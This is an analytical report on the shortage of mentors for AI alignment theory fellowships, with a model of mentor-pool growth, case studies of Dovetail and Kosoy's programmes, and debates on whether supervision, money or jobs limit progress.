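The finding about small advisers is based on totals over a whole career, so it may be less useful to a theory fellowship than it appears. An adviser with two students in 40 years may have left academia early or preferred other work, and may have been as busy as an adviser with ten. The researchers also chose the cut-off of three from patterns in the data rather than fixing it in advance, which makes the result a little less convincing.

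The outcome, a count of students, is also limited. Mathematicians who trained more students also published more, and members of the US National Academy of Sciences trained far more than others, so the count does reflect success to some degree. But it doesn't measure whether the students proved anything important. Lakoski, another of the magazine's interviewees, objected that it may not capture every aspect of a mentoring relationship. Malmgren and colleagues leave open whether their results hold outside academic mathematics.

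*Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, a later study of tens of thousands of scientists, did look at the quality of the work. It linked mentorship to a higher chance of producing celebrated research, and found that protégés had their greatest impact when they were intellectually independent of their mentors. This fits the warning that a mentor can help too much with choosing problems. It also suggests that, beyond some point, more hours with a mentor may not help a fellow much.

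### An illustrative calculation

The following example illustrates how the number of mentors might change if every new mentor is a former mentee. Most of its inputs are guesses.

A mentor with eight hours a week for supervision can take two mentees at three hours each, the average that MATS fellows reported in winter 2023–24, with two hours left over. At the median of two hours, the mentor could take four, and at the one-hour minimum, eight. The mentor's capacity therefore depends heavily on the hours each mentee needs, which MATS knows only from fellows' estimates and no one has measured for theory.

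The number of newcomers a mentor can take each year also depends on how long each one stays. MATS moved to three programmes a year in 2026. A mentor who took two new people each time would supervise six a year, but about three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months. If both mentees stayed for a full year, the mentor would have room for only two a year. Three a year is a reasonable estimate within this range.

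Let M(t) be the number of mentors in year t and k the number of mentees each one supervises in a year. A share p of the mentees become mentors themselves after a delay of T years, and a share d of the existing mentors leave each year. Then

M(t+1) = (1 − d)·M(t) + p·k·M(t+1−T)

The first term counts the mentors who stay, and the second counts the former mentees who are now ready to mentor. Suppose there are ten mentors at the start, k is 3, p is 0.05, d is 0.1 and T is 5, and nobody graduated before year 0. For four years mentors leave and no one replaces them, so the pool falls to 9, 8.1, 7.3 and then 6.6. In year 5, 5% of the 30 mentees from year 0 become mentors, which adds 1.5 and brings the pool up to 7.4. It returns to ten in about year 13.

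The pool of mentors grows in the long run only if each mentor produces more than one successor on average. If a tenth of mentors leave each year, a mentor stays for ten years on average and, at three newcomers a year, supervises 30 people. One in twenty of them becomes a mentor, so each mentor produces 1.5 successors. In general, if d is the fraction of mentors who leave each year, k the number of newcomers each mentor supervises a year, and p the fraction of newcomers who become mentors, each mentor produces p·k/d successors, and the pool grows only if p·k is greater than d.

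The same condition follows from the equation. In the long run the pool changes by a constant factor λ each year, and putting this into the equation gives

λ = 1 − d + p·k·λ^(1−T)

As λ increases, the left side rises while the right side falls (or stays level if T is 1), so the two meet at a single point. At λ = 1 the right side equals 1 − d + p·k. This is more than 1 only if p·k exceeds d, and then the two sides meet at a λ above 1. The delay T affects how fast the pool grows or shrinks, but not whether it grows or shrinks.

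| Share of mentees who become mentors (p) | p·k | Successors per mentor | Long-run change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.09 | 0.9 | −0.7% |
| 5% | 0.15 | 1.5 | +3.2% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3.0 | +10.3% |

If 5% of mentees become mentors, the pool of mentors takes about 22 years to double, and if 10% do, it takes about seven. A fellowship that doubles this share therefore does far more for the field than you would expect from its ratio of fellows to mentors.

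The equation treats k and p as independent, but a mentor who takes more people may teach each of them less. Taking two mentees a year instead of three produces a larger pool only if p rises by more than half. The 37% advantage among mathematicians would not be enough, even if it were entirely due to closer attention and carried over to p in full. A mentor who wants to increase the supply of mentors should hesitate to turn away a third mentee, unless taking the third would ruin the supervision of the other two.

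The input p matters most, and nobody has measured it. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security and that around 10% have co-founded organisations or research teams, but someone can do either without ever supervising a theorist. The delay T is also unknown. A capable mathematician might be ready to mentor after two years in the field or only after ten.

Nobody has measured d for theorists either, but lists of MATS mentors give some indication for mentors in general. Only six of the 15 mentors who took part in summer 2023 are among the 23 named for the following winter. The other nine can't all be counted as departures, because mentors sometimes skip a round and come back. Vanessa Kosoy returned that winter after missing the summer, and Perez was supervising fellows in the autumn between the two. The number of mentors available for any one programme can therefore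 be well below the number willing in principle.

Chance also matters when the pool is this small. With ten mentors, a d of 0.1 means one person leaves in the first year, but several can leave at once, as when MIRI ended a whole team of theorists in a single month in 2024. If T is about five years, nothing a fellowship does for its mentees can prevent a decline in the first four. Only keeping existing mentors or recruiting new ones from other fields could prevent it, and in this example one outside recruit a year would hold the pool at ten.

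## Case reports: theory fellowships run by one or two mentors

MIRI trained newcomers in agent foundations long before the present fellowships began. In the 2010s it invited mathematicians and programmers to workshops lasting about a week, and from 2015 it ran a summer fellows programme of two or three weeks with the Center for Applied Rationality, a Berkeley non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. Dovetail's website describes Alex Altair as a former MIRI fellow. MIRI still has a fellowship, but it is in technical governance, the technical side of regulating AI, and one of its main goals is to find full-time staff for MIRI's technical governance team (yams, peterbarnett and colleagues, 2025). Today a newcomer who wants to work on agent foundations may well end up in a group run by one or two people.

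### Dovetail's first fellows

Altair first tried leading a group in early 2024, with a three-month project at AI Safety Camp. That September he advertised a paid fellowship, for which the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker concerned with risks to humanity's future, gave him $60,000. Fourteen people applied, and Altair interviewed four and accepted three. A participant from the camp project joined automatically as the fourth fellow.

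Altair explains the rejections in his *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*. Some applicants had no particular interest in agent foundations and seemed to be applying for everything related to AI. Others had research interests too far from his own or did not know enough mathematics. He also turned away people who were too advanced, in their mathematics or their careers, for him to help.

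This last reason is worrying because experienced mathematicians probably need less time than undergraduates to become senior theorists, which should make them the most valuable applicants when supervisors are scarce. A larger programme could have matched them with a different mentor.

The fellows earned $25 an hour, and by mid-February Altair had paid them about $24,000 in total. That comes to nearly 1,000 hours, or about 240 each, which is six weeks of full-time work. The fellows had chosen to work fewer hours than he had budgeted for, so he had money left to extend the fellowship by four months. He would still have liked more funding, because the applicants were so good.

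The fellows spent most of the first three months learning the background, as had happened at AI Safety Camp. They organized their own sessions to read papers and textbooks together, and they wrote four explainers, two opinion pieces and two posts with original results that Altair calls small. For example, one theorem in *Our Writings* is about regulators, meaning anything that keeps an outcome steady, as a thermostat does with temperature. In 1970 Conant and Ashby published what they said was a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Dovetail's version covers regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment.

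Nobody had written a paper by the time of the retrospective. Altair thought that three months was usually too short for useful results in agent foundations, but he also put some of the blame on his own skill. He could think of other researchers who had produced the kind of result he wanted in three months, and noted that a professor with an established lab can more easily spin off small projects that lead to papers. If he is right, the same four people might have produced more in that time with a more senior mentor.

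Altair had also let the fellows work on whatever interested them most, and they chose four different projects. He could not keep up with the technical details of all four, even when he had proposed the project, and he thought this made him less useful to the fellows. They also collaborated less than they might have. The weekly group meetings were too short for everyone to follow each other's work, and he wished he had asked the fellows to present their projects to each other after a few weeks. He thought some of them would have been just as happy with another project, so he could have had people work together. Neel Nanda's ten fellows at MATS worked in pairs, so he had only about one more project to follow than Altair did.

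Altair said he had not produced a result in three years of research and was unsure how good he was at mathematics or at leading a group. He thought much of his value to the fellows came from being older and having worked at several companies. He had also been around people concerned with AI risk since about 2010. Altair would not have counted as a "senior theorist" in the strict sense in early 2025, although he was supervising four people.

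The anonymous feedback from people in his groups was almost entirely positive, but Altair gives it little weight because he has repeatedly seen other people attract funding and followers without, in his opinion, making good use of either. His account is more convincing about what went wrong than about what went well, since he had little reason to exaggerate his failures. We can't know from his account what the four fellows would have done with the same money and no mentor.

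### Two leaders and a second cohort

By September 2025 Dovetail had a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds ambitious research. It also had a second leader, Alfred Harwood, one of its first four fellows. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists Dovetail under Harwood's name among 15 small projects, each with a budget of up to £500,000.

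The calculation in the previous section assumed that one mentee in twenty becomes a mentor, after a delay of five years. At Dovetail, one mentee in four became a mentor in about a year. A single promotion is far too little to estimate a rate from, and Harwood began by leading alongside Altair rather than alone. But it shows that a mentee can become a mentor in less than five years, though Altair's own path was much longer.

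| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Fellows | 4 | At least 7 | 4–6 planned |
| Pay | $25 an hour | £36,000 a year, full-time | £30 an hour |
| First term | About 3 months | 10 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Extension | 4 months | Up to a year in total | Only if funding allowed |
| Funder | Long-Term Future Fund | ARIA | ARIA |

In 2025, Dovetail was open to applicants ranging from keen undergraduates to postdocs. It had also relaxed its upper limit, and invited people with far more mathematical expertise than either of its leaders to discuss whether joining made sense.

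The leaders estimate that the background takes about six weeks, which leaves four weeks of a ten-week term for research. Fellows who choose to work half-time have less, since they work only about 200 hours over the term. The first fellows averaged 240 hours and spent most of them on background, so a half-time fellow could easily finish the term without doing any research.

Dovetail had planned for four to six fellows, but at least seven took part that winter. Each fellow again had a separate project, so each leader had three or four to follow, only slightly fewer than the number Altair had found to be too many. This time some of the projects were on related subjects. Santiago Cifuentes and Margot Stakenborg both worked on world models, and Winter Cross and a fellow called Vardhan both studied agents as machines with a finite number of internal states. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate,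 wrote an explainer of computational mechanics, a theory of how to predict a random process from its past. Adragna examined the assumptions behind the hypothesis that different minds form the same concepts, and Guillermo Martin looked at the claim that maximizing a reward can express any goal.

### What the fellows have proved

Cifuentes's paper on world models appeared in February 2026, about three months into the fellowship, so results don't always take longer than a term. The original theorem requires an agent that can handle every goal of a given depth n, and the number of these goals is doubly exponential in n. Cifuentes's version requires only a singly exponential number of goals and still gives a better estimate of the world, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log n / n instead of 1/√n. Ignoring constants, the error at a depth of 100 is about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

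*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Altair, Harwood and José Faustino on world models in agents that maximize a reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which is about language models that predict how an environment will respond to an agent, cites Cifuentes. These citations show that Dovetail's work is reaching other researchers, though they are weak evidence of how much those researchers used it.

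Cross's main result from the fellowship is more typical of what a newcomer can do in a term. It concerns whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. The usual counterexample is a large enough lookup table, which can list the right action for each of a great many situations without having any interesting structure. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* avoids this counterexample by letting the environment grow. As it grows, a policy (a rule for choosing actions) faces more and more goals, and Cross calls the policy robust if its total success keeps rising fast.

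Any finite lookup table eventually runs out of entries and falls back on a default action, such as turning left. From then on, its success grows no faster than that of a policy that always turns left. So a policy that is more robust than every one-action policy cannot be a finite lookup table. It must take each of at least two actions in infinitely many situations. A machine with finitely many internal states can only do this by looping, and Cross shows that it needs at least two loops.

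Cross admits that two loops are far from anything people would call an agent. The proof is short, and a capable peer could check it. The question it starts from is harder to find, and for that Cross built on Altair's earlier attempt to formalize the same problem. A mentor who had published no results could still provide a starting point for a new result.

The cohort's most ambitious work took longer. Dovetail's 2025 list of project ideas had included formalizing the fragility of value, the most open of the problems described in the first section. By summer 2026, Cross, Cymbalista, Harwood and Faustino had done this together in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026). Several people, including one of the leaders, worked on one problem, which is close to what Altair wished he had arranged in the first round.

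They assume that humans assign a value f to each possible state of the world, and that training gives an AI its own value function g, which is close to f but may not be identical. The AI then optimizes the world for g with some amount of power k. One of their examples multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(k·g) and rescales, so the states with the highest g become increasingly likely as k grows. They call g catastrophic if unlimited power drives the expected value of f to its minimum, regardless of the starting probabilities or the method of optimization.

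Their railway example has two trains and two switches, which gives four possible states.

| State | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Training has gone wrong in only one of the four states. If the states are equally likely at first, the chance of a crash is 25% and the expected human value is 0.5. The formula gives a 70% chance of a crash when k is 10, and more than 99% when k is 50.

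Cross and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever humans consider no state perfect and training allows an error in even one state. A catastrophic g exists exactly when the permitted share of wrong states is at least 1/N, where N is the number of states. With 20 switches, there are about a million states, and training would have to be right about all of them to rule out a catastrophic g. The proof constructs g by giving the state humans like least the highest possible value and leaving all other values unchanged. If the states form a continuum, g can have a thin spike at the worst point, and no test that allows any error can rule this out.

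The railway theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions, so its worth depends on whether those definitions resemble real training. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not very natural and that they have shown only that catastrophic value functions exist, which leaves open how likely training is to produce one. Cross has since written a post on the probability of an event when simpler functions are more likely, which is one way to approach that question.

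Another theorem in the paper seems more informative. In 2020 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied an AI that ignores something humans care about. Cross and colleagues instead suppose that the AI cares about all the same things as humans but trades them off differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, and still maximize the number of meals by serving terrible food. The theorem covers every outcome in which nothing humans care about can improve without something else getting worse. For any of these outcomes, even the one humans like least, some AI that cares about all the right things would prefer it to every other.

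The second cohort produced much more in total than the first. The second leader may have contributed to this, but the cohort also had more fellows, and different ones. Some could stay for up to a year, and they had better AI tools. Cifuentes might have written the same paper with little supervision. It is impossible to tell from the publications or Altair's retrospective which of these explains the difference, and nobody has followed the applicants Dovetail rejected to see whether they went on to do theory anyway.

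### A shorter round in 2026

The next round was less suited to a project like the one on fragility of value. Dovetail (2026) had to finish the round by mid-August because of its funding conditions, and could not promise an extension. Pay rose to £30 an hour, but applicants now had to live in the UK. Two of the four researchers who wrote about the fragility of value, Cymbalista and Faustino, are affiliated with the University of São Paulo, and the residency rule would have excluded them unless they were living in the UK.

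The leaders used their own time better in some ways. They wrote one-page descriptions of several problems for applicants to choose from, and they dropped the final interview and chose fellows by their written proposals. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) circulated the advertisement, which asked for strong mathematical research ability but did not require experience in AI safety. Fellows recruited this way are likely to need the full six weeks of background, which would leave them four weeks.

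The funding may change. ARIA had supported Dovetail under a research area that *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) first set out. In August 2026, the month the fellowship had to end, ARIA moved that area into another, called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

### Kosoy's fellows at PIBBSS and CORAL

Vanessa Kosoy, who leads CORAL, offered to mentor PIBBSS fellows in summer 2026 on the learning-theoretic agenda, her mathematical theory of agents. Applicants needed a strong background in mathematics and had to have proved non-trivial theorems of their own. Kosoy strongly preferred people with academic writing experience, ideally including at least one paper or preprint. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. Some of the people Altair thought too advanced for him to help in 2024 would have been ordinary applicants to work with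 Kosoy.

Kosoy can skip much of a supervisor's usual work with such people, because they already know how to write a proof and what to do when one fails. A reading list and recorded lectures cover the background, so she doesn't need to explain the agenda from the beginning to every cohort. Each fellow has to pick a project from her list, alone or in a group. A typical project takes an idea that is already part of the agenda and explains it in more detail or more rigorously than anyone has so far, perhaps with proofs of some basic results that later work will need. Kosoy had given her MATS fellows projects of similar difficulty.

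PIBBSS fellows who did exceptionally well could go on to a paid fellowship at CORAL, if there was money for it. CORAL is another of the 15 projects on ARIA's list. The extension matters even for fellows who can already do research, because researchers usually start by explaining someone else's idea before they prove a theorem of their own.

Kosoy believes that her agenda has plenty of problems that people could start on in parallel, and that it mainly lacks researchers. Her way of supervising suits that belief, since one person can write a list of problems for many fellows, but it gives the fellows less practice in choosing problems.

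### Fitting one agenda

Kosoy and Altair disagree about how much mathematics a newcomer should already know, but both look for people who fit their own agendas. Altair rejected applicants whose interests were too far from his, and Dovetail accepts other project proposals only if they fall within its research programme. This is sensible for a mentor with little time, who can judge work close to their own much faster than other work. But it means that a good applicant with an unusual idea may find nobody to supervise it, even when every mentor has room.

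The fellows also share the risk that their mentor has chosen the wrong research agenda. Altair has said that he wants to decide which problems Dovetail spends its resources on, though he would like people to identify the group with its research agenda rather than with him. A fellow who spends a year on one agenda may later conclude that another was better. A doctoral student in this position can often move to another adviser in the same department, but a Dovetail fellow has fewer alternatives because the group has only two leaders and no office.

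Harwood's promotion has made Dovetail less dependent on Altair, since fellows now have someone else to ask when one leader is busy or leaves. The learning-theoretic agenda is more fragile because it has the equivalent of only about three full-time researchers. If Kosoy stopped mentoring, a fellow halfway through one of her projects would have perhaps two people left to ask whether it was worth finishing.

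## Interviews and arguments: whether supervision is the real limit

Altair had trouble following four projects at once, and Kosoy has more problems than people to work on them. These two small groups can't show whether a shortage of supervisors is holding back the whole field, which might just as well lack money, jobs or suitable newcomers. MATS has twice interviewed employers and funders, who see more of the field than any one mentor does.

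### What employers and funders told MATS

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and government bodies. A major complaint at technical organisations was a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Some had the money to hire but held back because each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality fell. They looked instead for people who needed almost no supervision, which usually meant experienced researchers who could set their own agendas.

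An employer with no time to train anyone also has to avoid hiring mistakes. Interviewees said the best evidence about a candidate, ahead of interviews and publications, was having worked with the candidate or a reference from a trusted colleague whose standards they knew. General academic references counted for little, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". This makes the shortage harder to fix, because a newcomer needs a reference from a known researcher to get a job, and few newcomers have worked with one.

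The interviewees also found that three-month fellowships were often too short to tell whether a fellow could work well without close supervision. The problem is probably worse in theoretical research, where a fellow may spend most of that time on background reading.

The one exception to the general complaint was that some large organisations had senior people with time to supervise but could not hire because of internal headcount limits.

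MATS classifies researchers as Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing agenda; Connectors, who create new agendas; and Amplifiers, who manage people and projects. In late 2025 technical employers still mostly wanted Iterators, but a majority expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the everyday experimental work. A senior theorist in agent foundations is much closer to a Connector than to an Iterator, so if this forecast is right, it is good news for theory fellows. It would also make the shortage of supervisors more serious, because only a few people can teach newcomers to set an agenda, far fewer than can teach them to run experiments.

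An earlier MATS report, published in May 2024 and based on 31 interviews, gave a rather different picture. Few organisations then wanted Connectors, because most small ones had formed around a founder who already had an agenda. One interviewee, asked whether their organisation could use another "big ideas" person, said the ideas would have to be really good. MATS suspected that the field was attracting too many inexperienced Connectors. It had begun the study to check the common claim that AI safety mainly lacks research leaders, and concluded that this was only partly true. The claim applied mostly to medium-sized organisations, and even there, skill at managing people often mattered more than research insight.

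The shortage may have worsened between the two reports, as fellowships sent many more juniors into the field. But the reports could also differ because different people answered the questions or because the terms changed meaning. In 2024 a Connector was someone who linked theory to current experiments, while in the newer report it is someone who creates an entirely new paradigm. A commenter asked whether anyone had checked the accuracy of the 2024 predictions. MATS had not done so formally, but its impression was that the predictions had pointed in the right direction.

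Teichman describes the newer findings as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees complained about supervision. MATS chose which organisations to interview, and most of the interviewees' comments on technical work concern experiments and engineering. MATS trains researchers with donated money, and the report includes thanks to three donors and an invitation to donate. A shortage that better training could relieve is therefore a convenient finding for MATS. Other findings are less convenient, such as the complaint about short fellowships and the expectation that demand for junior technical staff will fall within two to five years.

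Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes as TsviBT, made a more basic objection to the 2024 report. He argued that MATS had asked organisations whom they wanted to hire, which is a different question from what kind of work would solve the alignment problem. If existing organisations are working on the wrong things, their hiring needs are a poor guide to what the field needs. MATS replied that it had only meant to describe the job market, and changed the report's title.

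In the same discussion, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that agent foundations seemed particularly short of high-quality mentors, and invited experienced researchers in the field to get in touch. This was one programme leader's impression, but Kidd had been trying to recruit such mentors, and the published findings from both sets of interviews are less specific about theory.

### Money

Altair would have liked funds for more fellows in 2024 because the applicants were so good. If most mentors are in his position, the field could train more theorists right away by paying for more places.

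MATS's experience supports this for AI safety in general. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 prospective mentors applied and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to accept only 80 fellows. One commenter, who had assumed that senior researchers were too busy to supervise anyone, called the number of volunteers "wild".

Theory looks similar at first. The closest MATS had to a theory track that winter was "agency", which covered agent foundations, cooperation between AI systems and learning human values. Fifteen people applied to mentor in it. MATS accepted six, who took on ten fellows, and turned away the other nine only months after Kidd had asked for more mentors.

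It is hard to tell how many of the nine were senior theorists. MATS chose mentors mainly by the ratings of twelve outside advisers. It accepted applicants who averaged at least 7 out of 10, and some who averaged between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied. Only one of the advisers worked on agent foundations, so a low rating might mean that an applicant was a weak mentor, or only that the advisers did not know the subject well. MATS accepted 40% of applicants in the agency track and 45% in the others, so there is little sign that it treated theorists more harshly.

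Dovetail is a better test because its funding grew. Its second grant was much larger than its first, but the number of fellows grew only about as fast as the number of leaders. Much of the new money must therefore have gone to longer and better-paid fellowships. With more money in 2024, Altair might have hired people he had no time to help. The number of supervisors seems to have mattered more than money at Dovetail.

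Money also affects how many supervisors there are. A funder can't turn a newcomer into a senior theorist within a year, but it can pay a senior theorist to mentor after they have lost a salary, as Demski did at MIRI.

### Jobs after a fellowship

Perhaps newcomers get enough supervision and then find no work. In that case a larger fellowship would only add people to the queue.

There are very few jobs in agent foundations. The organisations that specialise in it have about eight full-time staff between them, and MATS added a note to its 2024 report warning of few openings for theoretical research that is not tied to present AI systems. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), MATS's unsigned analysis of applications for its summer 2026 programme, reports that 36 of the 126 people who received offers had ticked theory as an interest. Theory at MATS is much broader than agent foundations,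 and many of the 36 had ticked other tracks too. But if one in five of them wanted a career in agent foundations, this round alone would produce about seven job-seekers, almost as many people as the specialist organisations employ full-time.

Figures for fellows in general are much more encouraging. MATS reports that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. It has also recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for its extension, so many can put off looking for a job. In a 2025 alumni survey, MATS (2026) found that at least 83% of respondents from each recent cohort worked at an AI safety organisation. That survey overstates the share, because alumni who have done well are more likely to answer. None of these figures separates theorists from other fellows, so someone who studied agent foundations for a year and then took a job running experiments counts as a success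 in all of them.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Chris Clay collected the profiles of more than 600 people from nine fellowships and found that over 10% did another fellowship afterwards. Clay thought this was inefficient. Some of these people probably could not find a job, but a second fellowship can also be a sensible way to finish a project, especially a theoretical one.

Teichman's interviews suggest that a lack of supervisors partly explains the lack of jobs, since employers with money were not hiring juniors they could not supervise. But if organisations badly needed people who could supervise theory, a well-known theorist like Demski should have found a job easily, and more than a month after leaving MIRI Demski had neither a job nor secure funding. A month is not long, but the case suggests that theory differs from the rest of AI safety. The employers MATS interviewed mostly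 need people who can supervise experiments, so hiring Demski would not have helped them. Supervisors are also scarce in agent foundations, but there are hardly any employers to compete for them.

### Whether more researchers means more progress

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that more researchers would finish the job much sooner, even if all of them had money, mentors and jobs. He argues that alignment researchers do not "stack", so a team four times as large would not finish in about a quarter of the time. Newcomers with the vision to lead research nearly always start a new direction. His examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy. He thought none of them had sped up the others' work much. One or two like-minded collaborators and good practical support might double a leader's speed. Soares had tried several ways to get leaders to work in the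 same direction, and all of them had failed.

He illustrates the worry with a toy model in which every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years of work. Adding more leaders, even a hundred, would not shorten that time.

One commenter objected to the fixed 30 years and suggested a random time with the same average. Suppose the time each approach needs follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years. The chance that one approach is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30), so the chance that n independent approaches are all unfinished is e^(−nt/30). The average wait for the first success is therefore 30/n years. Ten leaders working independently would wait three years on average, the same as ten who combine their work perfectly.

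Another commenter pointed out that Soares is still partly right if every approach needs some minimum time. If each approach takes at least 10 years, followed by a random wait that averages 20 years for a single leader, the expected time with n leaders is 10 + 20/n years. That is 30 years with one leader and 12 with ten, and adding more leaders can't bring it below 10.

In the version of this arithmetic without a minimum, assistants who double a leader's speed cut the average wait from 30 years to 15, the same as adding one more leader. If Soares is right that support can do no more than this, a mentor with ten mentees gains little from the last eight as long as they remain assistants. If two of the ten become leaders while the other eight keep assisting, the average wait falls from 15 years to 7.5. A fellowship would therefore hardly help if it only gave a mentor more assistants, but it could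 help a great deal if it produced people with their own approaches.

Some people who replied to Soares blamed the field's habits rather than its subject. One argued that academics have to build on earlier work to get published, while the online forums where much alignment research appears reward people for reinventing ideas in their own terms. The commenter thought the study of agency would be several years further along if researchers had built on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work. Another commenter argued that even failed approaches help map the problem, so later leaders can start closer to a solution.

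Some theorists have built on each other's work. Cifuentes strengthened a theorem by researchers he had not worked with, and four people at Dovetail wrote the paper on the fragility of value together. Soares would probably answer that these are single results rather than whole agendas, and that he never denied that like-minded people can cooperate. His argument means that counting supervised newcomers is a bad way to measure progress, but it doesn't show that supervisors are plentiful.

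### Drift towards tractable problems

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth argues that most researchers end up working on problems where progress is easy, whether or not those problems matter. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when someone has fooled the sensors people rely on. She learns why this is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge the answer. After a few months he has some small but tangible results. He carries on, and funders keep paying him because his progress is easy to see. When this happens across the field, few people are left working on the hard problems.

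Wentworth thinks newcomers also turn away from hard problems by reflex. A third researcher, Carol, starts to wonder whether the problem could be solved without trusting the sensors. Within seconds she realizes she has no idea where to start, so she returns to something easier and justifies the switch afterwards.

Wentworth wants the field to recruit people with roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, rather than provide more mentoring, because such people recognise tools from other subjects that might apply. He had tried to train people who lacked this background and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He added in the discussion below *The Field of AI Alignment* that people could in principle learn most of this on their own, but that the main obstacle he saw for those who tried was motivation. If he is right, no mentor could supply the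 missing knowledge in a fellowship of two to six months.

A mentor could still have helped Alice. She needed someone to tell her whether three months without progress was normal for the problem or a sign that she was unsuited to it. She also needed evidence of her ability other than results. Teichman's interviewees trusted a good reference more than publications, so a letter from a respected theorist might have kept her in the field.

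Many of the replies dispute Wentworth's view of which problems matter. One commenter compared him to the linguists who dismissed early neural networks for learning only the surface of language and underestimated how much progress the networks represented. Wentworth answered that he accepted that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the poor work spreads most successfully. He exempted research on the inner workings of neural networks, which he thought might reach the core problems if it had about ten times as long as he expected. Another commenter called him far too confident about Alice and Bob, since no theoretical argument had ruled out either of their approaches. If that is right, Bob may have made a good choice.

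The disagreement has continued. In a later post, *PSA*, two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment observed that not much research unarguably tries to work out how to align a superintelligent AI. They took no position on whether that is bad. One person who replied considered foundational work underrated but thought it would be "a huge mistake" to conclude that incremental research does not help.

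Of the 2,203 people who applied to MATS for summer 2026, 687 (31%) selected theory, which suggests that newcomers don't avoid it at the start of their careers. Nobody has tracked how many of these applicants later leave theory. Newcomers may also feel pressure to choose safer projects within agent foundations, where extending a known theorem is less risky than finding a new definition. At Dovetail, the group that took on the most open-ended problem included one of the leaders. This fits the idea that supervision makes newcomers bolder, but it is only one project.

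A researcher MIRI once supported gave a different explanation for the lack of interest in hard theory. When MIRI effectively declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach like its own was doomed. Its pessimism also discouraged newcomers, who reasoned that they would fail anyway if MIRI was right, so they might as well assume it was wrong.

The comment most relevant to supervision came from a doctoral student in physics, the kind of person Wentworth wants to recruit. The student was already being paid to do research and had a record of taking on projects without the necessary background and working them out. The student wanted to work under someone for a while, even as a poorly paid assistant, and hoped that ideas would follow. The student's only lead was to look through MATS for something interesting, which the student feared would end in the kind of research Wentworth criticises.

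### Newcomers who must find their own way

Benson-Tilsen shares much of Wentworth's diagnosis but is more doubtful about what any supervisor can pass on. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, he tells newcomers that outsiders struggle to recognise the most important problems as important, so these problems attract less funding, fewer positions and less mentorship. He advises newcomers to expect to find their own way and to defer to others as little as possible.

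Benson-Tilsen worries most about background assumptions. Someone who accepts a senior researcher's view of what a mind is, or of which problems are solvable, may work for years before questioning it, and by then has built a career on it. He thinks senior theorists are probably mostly wrong about such things, in which case more supervision could produce more people with the same mistakes. But he also warns against newcomers who question everything to avoid hearing what experienced people have learned. His ideal mentor would explain why past approaches failed and let the newcomer choose what to try next. Kosoy's list of projects and Dovetail's research programme both steer newcomers more than that.

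One reader argued that if the important work is hard to recognise, so is the talent for it, and a gifted newcomer might have to spend years on more conventional research to earn anyone's trust. Benson-Tilsen agreed that this was a big problem and had no good answer. He had advised about ten people to take an ordinary job and spend five hours a week thinking about alignment from scratch. He did not know whether this had worked for any of them, and guessed that most people who try it adopt their employer's opinions instead.

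Benson-Tilsen would prefer funders to pay promising newcomers for one to four years of independent investigation. Kidd, who also makes grants, doubted that this was the right use of money if the newcomers had no adequate mentor and no way to learn whether their ideas were any good. Refine, an earlier incubator for people with unusual approaches to alignment, might have provided some evidence, but in the discussion both Benson-Tilsen and a sympathetic commenter judged it too short. The commenter noted that whoever ran a much longer programme would have to meet a high standard. Even a programme for independent thinkers would therefore probably need a senior theorist to choose them and to notice when one of them was stuck.

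### Observations that would tell the explanations apart

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, starts from the fact that far more people apply than the programmes can take. This surplus is weak evidence that supervision is the limit, because it would exist whether the programmes lacked mentors or money, and it can coexist with a lack of jobs.

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
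|---|---|---|
| Too few supervisors | Funded theory places stay empty because no mentor has time | Capable theorists volunteer and programmes turn them away |
| Too little money | Mentors take more fellows as soon as someone pays | A bigger grant leaves the number of fellows per mentor unchanged |
| Too few jobs | Fellows with strong references leave theory because they find no post | Theory posts stay vacant |
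| Leaders do not combine | Former fellows start new agendas and rarely use each other's results | Several leaders finish one agenda sooner together |
| Drift to tractable problems | Well-supervised fellows leave hard problems as often as others | Fellows with more of a mentor's time stay on them longer |
| Newcomers must find their own way | People funded without a mentor produce more original work | The same people get stuck on known dead ends |

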